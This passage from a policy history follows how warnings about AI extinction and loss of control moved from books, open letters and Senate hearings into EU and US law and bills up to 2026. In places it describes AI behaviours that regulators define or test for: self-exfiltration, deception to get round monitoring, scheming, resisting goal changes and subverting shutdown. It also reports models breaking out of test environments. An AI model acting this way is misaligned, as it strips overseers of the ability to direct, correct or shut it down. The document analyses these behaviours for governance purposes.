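Members of the European Parliament took the institute's letter more seriously. In April a dozen of those working on the AI Act wrote that they disagreed with its more alarmist statements but shared its core message. They named the letter, which is the strongest grade of evidence. They asked von der Leyen and President Biden to convene a summit on AI, but did not ask for the pause the letter had proposed.

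On 13 April the *Financial Times* published "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" by Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies. Hogarth thought that the usual abbreviation, AGI (artificial general intelligence), failed to convey the idea of "a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously" and could transform the world. The term "God-like" adds awe to that description but no detail. The essay mainly proposed that experts do the most dangerous work in a single sealed facility, which Hogarth called "the Island", and that governments outlaw attempts to build such systems anywhere else.

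### The Senate hearing of 16 May

A month later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee with Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus. In February 2015 Altman had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and had recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), records the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, reading the sentence about the threat back to him. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was the senator's own biggest nightmare.

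The sentence Blumenthal quoted from Altman was about extinction, but the senator asked about jobs. Altman answered that question at length and advised the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Marcus pointed out that Altman's worst fear was probably not employment, and that he had not said what it was. Altman then said he feared that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". The influence can be traced by name, since Blumenthal quoted Altman and Altman had credited Bostrom. Even so, Blumenthal's worry was still unemployment, as it had been before the hearing.

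Senator Josh Hawley wondered whether AI would resemble the printing press or the atom bomb. Senator Lindsey Graham compared it to nuclear power, pointing out that nobody can build a plant without a licence from a commission. Altman agreed that an agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licence. Montgomery, who had called AI "just a tool", wanted Congress to regulate particular uses and told Graham that she didn't think a new agency was necessary. Here the choice of comparison went with a choice of policy, much as Maas found when he studied how officials use analogies.

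The most productive exchange began when John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and then to name two or three reforms in plain English. Marcus proposed a safety review before any wide release, like the one for new drugs. Altman responded to Kennedy's scenario by suggesting tests that a model must pass, for example whether it can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Kennedy's phrase was crude and had no clear source in any book, and it attributed the danger to reckless people rather than to the machine, as Bostrom had. But it prompted an answer specific enough for testers to check and for drafters to use in legislation.

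The hearing record also shows traces of the pause letter. Blumenthal entered a memorandum, dated the day before, from the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the letter. Altman told the senators that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and did not plan to for the next six months. The letter had called for a pause of the same length, but one that outsiders could verify.

### One sentence, quoted by two leaders

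Two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with Russell and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. It also quotes Robert Oppenheimer and compares the moment to nuclear scientists' discussions before the atomic bomb.

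The statement doesn't explain how AI might cause extinction, how likely that is, or what anyone should do about it. That made it easy to quote, and people who disagreed on all three points could still sign it.

On 13 September 2023 von der Leyen (2023) read the one-sentence extinction warning in full to the European Parliament in her annual State of the Union address, attributing it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". Its effect on policy is hard to find. She next praised the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021, so the warning can't have prompted that law, though it may have strengthened her case for passing it quickly. The newer idea in the speech was a global panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that sums up climate science for governments. In the same passage she offered start-ups time on European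 supercomputers to train their models.

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted the same sentence at the Royal Society on 26 October, a week before he hosted the summit at Bletchley Park. He described a risk that "humanity could lose control of AI completely" through what people sometimes call superintelligence, but said this was among the most unlikely and extreme cases and not something to lose sleep over at present. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and said Britain would not rush to regulate, because it made little sense to write laws for something nobody yet fully understood.

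One leader quoted the statement while asking Parliament to finish a law, and the other quoted it while explaining why he did not want one. Neither misused it, because it warned of a risk without proposing a remedy, so it was compatible with almost any policy.

### Westminster

Extinction came up in the British Parliament before any of the 2023 letters were published. In January of that year Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, told the Commons science committee that superhuman AI carried a different class of risk because "it could kill everyone". Cohen and his colleague Michael Osborne based their evidence on research, including some of Cohen's own papers. Legislators therefore heard this warning directly from technical authors rather than through a bestseller.

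Two days after the extinction statement appeared, Sunak tried to reassure people who had read that AI posed an existential risk "like pandemics or nuclear wars", repeating the statement's comparison. On 18 June his government chose Hogarth, who had written a popular essay warning about AI, to lead its new Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million to spend. His appointment is fairly strong evidence of participation, because he then helped to decide what the state would do. It is less certain that the essay got him the job. He was appointed only nine weeks after it appeared, but he also had ten years' experience of investing in technology companies and co-wrote a well-known annual report on the state of AI.

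Official language did not adopt Ian Hogarth's phrase "God-like AI". The body he led became the Frontier AI Taskforce and then the AI Safety Institute, and neither name used the phrase. The body also differed from the "Island" he had proposed, since it tested companies' models with their agreement and had no power to forbid anything.

Hansard, the record of UK parliamentary debates, shows the same softening of language. On 24 July 2023 Lord Ravensdale moved that the House of Lords take note of "advanced artificial intelligence" and its "associated risks", wording broad enough to cover both extinction and exam cheating. In August the Commons committee that had heard Cohen listed twelve challenges for AI governance and put the "existential" challenge last. By July 2024 the King's Speech, which sets out a new government's plans, referred only to requirements for developers of "the most powerful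 artificial intelligence models". Anyone who had followed the debate would recognise the worry behind that phrase, but the King did not state it. Blunter language returned in December 2025, when the campaign group ControlAI announced that more than a hundred UK parliamentarians backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, compared the peril of superintelligence to that of nuclear war.

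### The "doomsday" forum

In late 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held a series of closed meetings on AI, for which the guests wrote public statements. The 6 December meeting was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", so a phrase from headlines became the name of an official event. The guests included Russell, Bengio and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which Yudkowsky had co-founded), as well as sceptics such as the computer scientist Andrew Ng.

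Omaar (2023), a sceptic, gave Hogarth's essay its fullest treatment in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, a statement for the think tank ITIF. Omaar named the "now-viral" article, quoted its definition and complained that the religious language would polarise the debate. But Omaar also defined existential harms as those that would "annihilate humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", almost exactly the words Bostrom had used in 2002. A critic of the movement's rhetoric had adopted the movement's central definition, which suggests that the definition is more useful than the rhetoric.

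Omaar compared the fear of God-like AI with the fear, around 2008, that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. The "God particle" had also got its nickname from a popular book. The comparison is a better argument against the word "God-like" than against the worry itself. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays with more energy than the collider would produce had been striking the Earth and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them. Nobody has a similar record for machines cleverer than people. Omaar did not dismiss the risk, but accepted that policymakers could not know which experts were right, and proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, which would develop tests for AGI and prepare a plan for when somebody built it.

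### Who spoke at the Senate's hearings

These episodes leave open how far the companies themselves shaped what lawmakers believed. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six of the Senate subcommittee's "Oversight of AI" hearings, held between May 2023 and September 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, coded passages of one to six lines by theme and wrote memos on the beliefs about AI that recurred. Three came up often among the industry's representatives and then among the senators:

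- AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman hoped that future tools would help to cure cancer and admitted that current systems could not. By July Blumenthal was listing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".
- AI is inevitable. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle", and William Dally of the chip company Nvidia said that the genie was already out.
- American companies are building technology that serves American values, so strict regulation would help China. Leach calls this "AI nationalism".

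Leach argues that the belief in inevitability directly affected how senators saw their own role, because it made a halt seem impossible. The best example is from the second hearing in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), on 25 July. Blumenthal acknowledged that experts had written in favour of a pause, clearly referring to the March letter, but said "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared the industry to a gold rush in the Wild West. Two of the three witnesses, Russell and Bengio, had signed the letter.

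But the image of the gold rush can also support regulation. Blumenthal went on to complain that there were no rules and few "law enforcers out there". Altman had proposed a licence that an agency could withdraw, and Blumenthal had said in May that the government ought to restrict or even ban some extreme uses. Leach therefore goes too far in writing that neither man would consider regulation to slow development or limit the companies' power.

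The genie metaphor is even weaker evidence. Booker used it in May, and Dally did not testify until 12 September, according to Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, so Booker did not learn it from Nvidia. Both were probably using an everyday idiom. Marcus immediately told Booker that "there are more genies yet to come, from more bottles", and gave machines that improve themselves as an example, which implied that lawmakers still had something to decide.

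Whether industry dominated the hearings depends on how one counts. Leach's text puts it at ten of sixteen participants, but the appendix lists 21 people:

| Hearing | Witnesses appearing for AI or chip companies | Other witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI (May 2023) | Altman, Montgomery | Marcus |
| Principles for regulation (July 2023) | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Bengio, Russell |
| Legislating (September 2023) | Dally, Brad Smith of Microsoft | Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor |
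| Journalism (January 2024) | None | Three media executives and an academic |
| Election deepfakes (April 2024) | Three heads of start-ups | New Hampshire's secretary of state |
| Insiders' perspectives (September 2024) | None | Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, William Saunders, David Evan Harris |

So eight of the 21 witnesses appeared for such companies. Mitchell also worked for one, the start-up Hugging Face, but Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, lists her as a former Google researcher. Adding everyone the appendix lists as having a past or partial tie to the industry brings the total to thirteen, but several of them came to criticise it. The witnesses at the last hearing, for example, included Saunders, who had left OpenAI, and Toner, who had been on the board that briefly dismissed Altman.

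The academics also held some of the beliefs that Leach attributes to industry. Russell told the senators that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach remarks that he offered no evidence for the figure, but Russell derives a very similar one in his popular book *Human Compatible*. If AI gave everyone on Earth the living standard of a comfortable person in a rich country, world output would rise about tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the extra $674 trillion a year is worth about $13.5 quadrillion today ($674 trillion / 0.05). Every assumption in this calculation is open to doubt, but the number came from an academic's book and not from a company.

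Extinction also came up at these hearings mainly through people outside the companies. Toner told the senators that the technology the companies were trying to build could at worst lead to "literal human extinction", and that the public underestimated how seriously people in the industry took this risk. Nobody from the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety testified at any of the six hearings, so campaigners depended on written submissions and on academics who agreed with them.

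Leach's argument about what the companies stood to gain is better supported. When Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few firms to dominate AI, Altman saw benefits as well as dangers, because regulators would have fewer companies to watch at "the absolute, like, bleeding edge". Regulators may well find that true, but it is also convenient for OpenAI. Like other studies of framing, Leach's can't show who got a belief from whom. It also gives representative quotations but no counts, so readers can't tell how common each belief was or how often witnesses challenged it.

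### "Science fiction", and the reply

Critics often tell lawmakers who repeat these warnings that they have been watching too many films. Researchers told a House of Lords committee, which reported in 2018, that Hollywood and sensational journalism had given the public an unduly negative view of AI. In June 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the fear that AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous". The campaign group AlgorithmWatch makes a more careful criticism. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that they take long-term risks seriously but think that extreme positions built on ideas such as "superintelligence" are analytically weak and undermine governance.

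Senator Richard Blumenthal anticipated the charge of science fiction when he opened the July 2023 hearing. "The future is not science fiction or fantasy", he said, adding that it had already arrived, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Senator Bernie Sanders also rejected the charge in a 2025 interview with Gizmodo, citing knowledgeable people who had told him they were afraid of losing control.

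Dismissing the danger as science fiction confuses how people picture it with whether it is real. People do picture it with the help of films, but the argument in *Superintelligence* doesn't require a machine that is conscious, angry or shaped like a person. Appealing to the authority of those who signed the warnings also has a weakness, since many of the most eminent signatories sell AI, and being good at building it doesn't make someone good at forecasting. The better answer is the kind that Altman gave Kennedy. Experiments can test whether a model can copy itself, deceive its testers or break into a bank's computers, and each result makes the scenario more or less realistic.

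A House Oversight subcommittee met company executives and academics on 16 April 2026 for a roundtable on AI and American power. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes members' worries about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had limited to selected customers because it could apparently get past traditional cybersecurity. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of ITIF, answered "I don't think it's going to kill us", and then asked the government to fund serious research on AI safety. Eric Burlison of Missouri used science fiction as praise, calling one company's automated factories the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen.

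### The Commission's sources

In the spring of 2025, von der Leyen told the Annual EU Budget Conference that the Commission had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). She was arguing for a more flexible budget, since nobody could tell what innovation would require by the end of the next one.

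The Irish Council for Civil Liberties used a freedom of information request to find the source of the forecast. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission eventually disclosed statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The date probably came from Amodei, who had written in a widely read essay the previous October that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that more than 70 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the claim. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI within a year, only that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested", which is a fair position but differs from what she had said.

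This episode is better evidence of industry influence than anything in the Senate hearings, because the Commission named its sources, and all three ran companies that profit when governments believe the forecast. That does not prove the forecast wrong, and progress in 2026 has fit it better than the letter's signatories would have expected. But the Commission could have consulted others. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median respondent gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Although that is a harder test than approaching human reasoning, the two forecasts together show how far the executives had departed from their colleagues.

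By then the same vocabulary had entered the European Commission's AI Continent plan. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) notes that the plan expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The plan uses this prospect to justify building data centres, whereas Bostrom and Russell used it in their books to argue for caution. Shrishak and Birhane object that both uses rest on speculation by chief executives, and they worry about the spending and the use of electricity and water.

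### Bans, emergencies and human control

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. The book argues that because engineers train AI models until they perform well, rather than writing their behaviour line by line, the models develop drives that nobody chose. It argues that a superintelligence with such drives would treat people as obstacles or raw material, however helpful it had seemed earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares accept only one remedy, an international ban, enforced if necessary by military strikes on illegal data centres. Critics reply that current models already learn many human values in training, and that the book gives no good reason why gradual testing must fail.

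A month later the Future of Life Institute published a second open statement. Its 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. The new statement asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Euronews counted more than 850 signatories, including Hinton, Bengio and Richard Branson, and Combs also names Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The signatories were a broader group than in 2023, but the demand was vaguer because it included no test for when a company had begun to build superintelligence.

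It is hard to show that the book influenced American politicians. Crane's question at the roundtable is almost a paraphrase of the title, but he does not mention the book in the account on Min's website, and the recent news about Mythos explains his question at least as well. Apart from that resemblance, only timing connects the question to the book. The evidence for Sanders is better. He discussed the dangers of AI with Hinton before an audience at Georgetown University in November 2025, so he had heard the warning from someone who signed both the 2023 statement and the 2025 one. In September 2026 he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and in a Senate speech in early December he called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a pause and a ban, *Newsweek* reported. The demand for a ban closely follows the one in the institute's statement. However, Sanders had already campaigned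 for years against the power of large technology companies, and the warnings gave him another argument for that campaign as well as a new fear.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, chose milder words on 30 November 2026. In a statement that his office titled "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI", he called on all nations to agree to that principle and warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point and begin to improve itself without human direction. Good described such a machine in 1965, and the idea passed through Bostrom's book and many technical papers before it reached Downing Street, so it cannot be credited to any single popular source. Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. His principle is similar to the European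 Parliament's in 2017, that people should control intelligent machines "at all times". Unlike the Parliament's sentence, disclosure and independent checks give governments something to verify.

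## What did "catastrophic risk" and "loss of control" become when drafters had to define them?

The leaders who repeated the extinction warnings of 2023 did not have to define "catastrophic" or "control", but drafters did, because a company has to know when it must file a report or pay a fine. Between 2022 and 2026, drafters tried definitions based on numbers of deaths, dollars and arithmetic operations, as well as lists of dangerous abilities. Sometimes they left the question to a regulator.

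### Extinction in a defence law

In June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT, four U.S. senators, including John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*. Congress passed a version of it that December as part of the annual defence act. *Global Existential Risks*, by the political scientist Roger Pielke, quotes its definitions. An existential risk is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". A global catastrophic risk is the risk of events serious enough to harm civilisation significantly, or set it back, on a global scale.

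The act's definition of existential risk is narrower than the one Nick Bostrom gave in 2002, which also counts a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom would call it an existential catastrophe if people survived for ever under machines they could not overrule, but under the act it would only be a catastrophic one. The senators' draft had defined global catastrophic risk more broadly, including events that would "destroy" civilisation, according to the summary on *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), a page in ProPublica's legislation tracker.

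The vocabulary came from academic philosophy. Toby Ord's popular book *The Precipice* spread it to general readers in 2020, but only timing connects the book to the bill.

The senators wanted an interagency committee, but Congress instead told the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an expert assessment. It appeared in late 2024 and covered AI as one of six hazards, alongside nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change. The act places no duties on companies, so nobody has had a reason to argue over what its definitions cover.

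Hassan soon gave "catastrophic" a more specific meaning. At a hearing published as *Advanced Technology* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2023), Hassan said Congress had paid too little attention to "so-called catastrophic risks", such as AI that helps terrorists develop unconventional weapons. Jeff Alstott of the research organisation RAND testified that a lone actor might eventually be able to cause a pandemic that killed millions, and asked for a requirement to report computing clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips. Hassan later co-sponsored the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department.

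### A presidential order and a governor's veto

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model". The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. Such a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in many contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples:

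- making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The third example turned the old fear that a machine would escape human control into something a tester can look for. But nobody could yet measure it reliably, so the reporting requirement was based on computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

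A chip that does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly what a leading AI chip of 2023 managed in practice, would need more than 3,000 years to do 10²⁶. Ten thousand such chips would need 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, so Alstott's clusters and the order's threshold describe projects of similar size. This is probably not a coincidence, since *Politico* reported that December that RAND had helped to draft the order. The number seems to have come from technical advisers rather than from a popular book or film.

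President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The department had proposed a permanent reporting rule but never finished it.

California's legislature tried to write the same concerns into law with SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. Critical harms included a weapon that caused "mass casualties", a term the bill did not quantify. They also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes committed by a largely unsupervised model, if these caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage. One of the bill's official sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had published the one-sentence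 statement on extinction. This is good evidence that the group took part in the legislative process, although the bill does not define extinction or use it as a test.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do.

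### One phrase from Bletchley to Brussels

Two days after Biden's order, 28 countries and the EU issued the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit on AI safety. It warned of substantial risks from "potential intentional misuse" or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". "Alignment" is researchers' term for getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. "Issues of control" might mean a chatbot that ignores its instructions or a machine that nobody can switch off. The wording is cautious partly because diplomats needed a text that both the United States and China could sign.

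Negotiators agreed on the main terms of the EU's AI Act five weeks after the Bletchley Declaration. Recital 110 of the final text says that "international approaches" have identified the need to watch for risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is the Declaration's exact wording. Because the phrase is unusual and is attributed to international sources, it almost certainly came from the Declaration.

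Most of the list that follows in Recital 110 comes from a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries had published two days before the Declaration. The recital repeats, almost word for word, the code's items on models that make copies of themselves or train other models, and on an event that starts a chain reaction affecting "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". So the EU's most explicit statement about losing control of AI is largely compiled from diplomatic texts, although popular warnings had helped to put the subject on the diplomats' agenda.

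The act's duties depend instead on the term "systemic risk", which Article 3 defines as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and must be able to spread widely through products built on the model. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most capable, a threshold one-tenth of the American figure. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, and the recital includes discrimination and disinformation along with weapons.

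"Loss of control" returned in July 2025, in the Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Companies may follow the code to show that they comply with the act. Signatories must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible sources of this risk, including a model's deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in its goals, and power-seeking.

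Readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* would recognise that list as the things a clever machine has reason to do whatever its goal. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, chaired one of the groups that wrote the code, so at least one signatory took part in the drafting. But by 2025 researchers had studied each of these behaviours for years, and the drafters could have written the list without consulting the book.

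The code's definition is clearer than the Bletchley phrase because it concerns what people can still do to the model, which an evaluator can test, and because it includes the word "reliably", so a shutdown that usually works may not be enough. The definition is weaker in application, because each company describes its own levels of risk and decides which of them it will accept, and the Commission then has to judge whether that was reasonable.

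### More than 50 people, more than $1 billion

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September and which took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

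Every part of this definition must be met. Several summaries miss this, including the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. They list the casualty figure and the model's conduct as separate items, as though any one were enough, which makes the law look far wider than it is. If a frontier model gave bad medical advice and 60 patients died, that would not count, because the model built no weapon, committed no listed crime and evaded no one's control. If a model helped a terrorist release a pathogen that killed 40 people and injured no one else, there would be too few casualties.

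The casualty threshold for catastrophic risk fell during drafting. An early analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives it as more than 100 people, and a later one gives more than 50. This made the definition broader, but another change made it narrower. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a draft in which the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The enacted law covers only harm from a single incident. If one flaw led a model to help two unconnected attackers, and each killed 30 people, the earlier draft might have treated the 60 deaths as one course of conduct. Under the enacted law, they would count as two incidents, both below the threshold.

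Large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Every developer of a frontier model must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident matters more than the definition of catastrophic risk, because it triggers the report. It covers four events:

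- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- theft of or tampering with the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or bodily injury;
- "loss of control" that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

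The act does not define "loss of control". Instead, its injury requirement limits which cases count, and it excludes nearly every case researchers have observed so far.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. As the Future of Privacy Forum described it that October, the act required serious harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, a stricter test than California's, but its reporting trigger was wider. A developer would have had to disclose a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even when nobody was hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it close to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report incidents.

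Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also starts in 2027. It adds annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks among the three laws.

### The federal bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the May 2023 hearing with Sam Altman, introduced their own bill in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the energy secretary could propose a new definition, subject to Congress's approval. Developers would have to submit these models to an Energy Department testing programme that would look for "adverse AI incidents",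 a term that includes loss-of-control scenarios, weaponisation by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior" and serious erosion of civil liberties.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario much more broadly than California does. Its definition includes a system that departs from its operators' rules, works beyond the scope they intended or subverts a shutdown. A coding assistant that edited one file it had been told to leave alone would fit. That breadth is acceptable in a list of things for government testers to study, but it would be unworkable as a trigger for fines. In September 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were pressing for a vote. The same day, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected no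 movement on any AI bill.

Two House members used the phrase "kill switch" as the title of a bill, nine years after the European Parliament put it in an annex. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the bill, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow a dangerous model, and would require companies to build the means to do so. The timing was partly due to OpenAI's recent disclosure of what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models.

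According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), there were three serious bills on frontier AI by December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of these bills and sets no binding safety standards. Its July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), copied California's list of critical safety incidents but removed the injury requirement, so any "loss of control" of a frontier model would count as one. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) confirms this reading. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted a similar choice in a June draft of a broader federal bill, which required neither actual harm nor a "single incident"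 but left out deception.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would go further and require approval before a company released an advanced model. Three months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had mentioned hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years" and described developers losing control of AI agents as "science fiction come to life". The bill responds to that concern with a licensing requirement much like the one Altman and Lindsey Graham had discussed in 2023.

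The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet federal standards, and hold developers liable for unintended acts against third parties. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with AI that speeds up AI research. The regulator could limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Most provisions would take effect after 18 months, but the power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately.

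Rep. Sara Jacobs defended the plan by citing a recent event rather than a forecast. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

Only one of the year's bills can be clearly traced to an open letter. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. The bill would have a federal centre track how far AI systems carry out AI research by themselves. The evidence for the link is that the office names the letter, and the monitoring duty also fits the letter's request for tools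 before limits.

### What counts as superintelligence

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would ban superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The wording about easy modification closely follows Biden's revoked order.

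Bostrom defines superintelligence as far outperforming people, but Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban it requires only that AI match them across a broad range of tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) obscures this difference by describing the test as AI that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Today's leading models prove famous theorems, write most of their makers' code and pass professional examinations, so a prosecutor could plausibly argue that they already qualify. The bill also prohibits systems with certain "precursor" traits. *Reason* magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

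The sponsors might welcome that result, since they also want to pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written rules. But a person who breaks the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a criminal law needs a boundary that people can see before they cross it. The drafters took the book's word for a stark idea and applied it to much nearer technology.

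| Text | Status in December 2026 | Deaths or injuries | Damage | Computing power | Main duty |
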